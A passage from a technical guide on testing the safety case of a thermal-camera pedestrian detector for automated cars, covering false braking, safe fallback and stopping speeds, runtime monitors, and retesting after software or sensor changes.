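If the teams find 12 and 10 weaknesses and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15, of which they have found 14. If only 2 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, of which they have found 20. The formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. Teams tend to find the same easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

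### False braking

The company must test for both misses and false braking using the same software version and confidence threshold, because a change that reduces one kind of error can increase the other, as SMIRK's anomaly filter did.

A limit on false positives per image is a poor guide to how often a car will brake unnecessarily. At ten frames a second, SMIRK's limit of 0.1% would allow 36 false positives an hour if the detector ran continuously. The real number would be far lower because the detector acts only when the radar reports an imminent collision. In the thermal example, one unnecessary braking in 100,000 hours at 30 frames a second is one in almost 11 billion frames.

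To prove this limit, the company would need about 300,000 hours of night driving without an unnecessary request. A thousand cars, each driving one hour a night, could collect these hours in 300 nights, with the software running in the background and unable to brake. The routes should include bus stations, steam vents and queues behind lorries, because driving only on empty motorways would provide little evidence.

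Even at that limit, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year at night would together brake hard without cause up to 3,000 times a year. The company should therefore also test how the car brakes. Braking gently at first gives the driver behind more time to react, but it leaves less distance to stop if the pedestrian is real.

### Safe fallback

When the thermal camera reports a fault or the car leaves its ODD, the vehicle needs a safe way to continue. In the example, it would tell the driver that night detection is limited and keep using the ordinary camera and radar to decide when to brake. It should not brake hard just because the thermal image has disappeared.

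A driverless car has to slow down to match what its remaining sensors can detect. If they find pedestrians reliably at distance d, the highest speed from which the car can stop is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

where a is the deceleration and t the delay before the brakes act. With a range of 20 m and a delay of half a second, the limit is about 52 km/h on a dry road (8 m/s²) and 39 km/h on a wet one (4 m/s²). If the remaining sensors are also unreliable, the car should stop somewhere safe.

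Failures that the camera does not report are the hardest to handle. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor that watches the AI component while it runs and puts the vehicle into a safe state when it detects a failure. If the detector fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the monitor catches 90% of those failures in time, unhandled failures remain in 1 of 10,000 encounters. But a monitor that checks only whether the image looks normal will not catch a missed pedestrian at thermal crossover, because the rest of the image looks normal.

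The company should test the fallback as thoroughly as the normal mode. An attacker might trigger it. Also, if a hot evening made hundreds of robotaxis stop in traffic at once, they could block ambulances.

### Testing again after a change

A safety case describes one combination of camera, software and vehicle. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a life cycle in which engineers maintain the argument as the system changes. For the thermal detector, they could decide in advance which claims to re-examine after each change.

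| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Detection in all six conditions, hot objects, attacks, fusion, false braking |
| New correction or equalization software | The same, using raw frames, plus fault detection |
| New sensor or lens | Every claim, with new recordings and a newly validated simulation |
| New confidence threshold | Detection in all six conditions, hot objects, attacks, fusion, false braking |
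| New braking software | Track runs, false braking, fallback |

When engineers run a retrained detector on earlier recordings, they should count all its failures, not only the new ones. If they check only for new failures and find none in 30,000 encounters, the retrained detector could still fail in up to 1 in 10,000 encounters that the old version handled correctly. If the old version's failure rate could also be as high as 1 in 10,000, the combined limit is 2 in 10,000. After five such updates, it could reach 6 in 10,000.

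Recordings become weaker evidence of safety as developers use them to improve the detector. If engineers retrain it after each failure on the same 30,000 encounters, it will eventually pass them all without necessarily improving on new ones. An independent team should withhold some recordings from the developers, use them only for release decisions, and replace them once the developers have seen the failures.

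Engineers may also need to re-examine a claim because of field data, even if the software has not changed. If the true rate of late detections were 1 in 10,000 encounters, the chance of seeing three or more in 5,000 encounters would be about 1.4%. Three late detections would therefore be enough reason to restrict the system's use on the kind of night when they occurred while engineers look for the cause.
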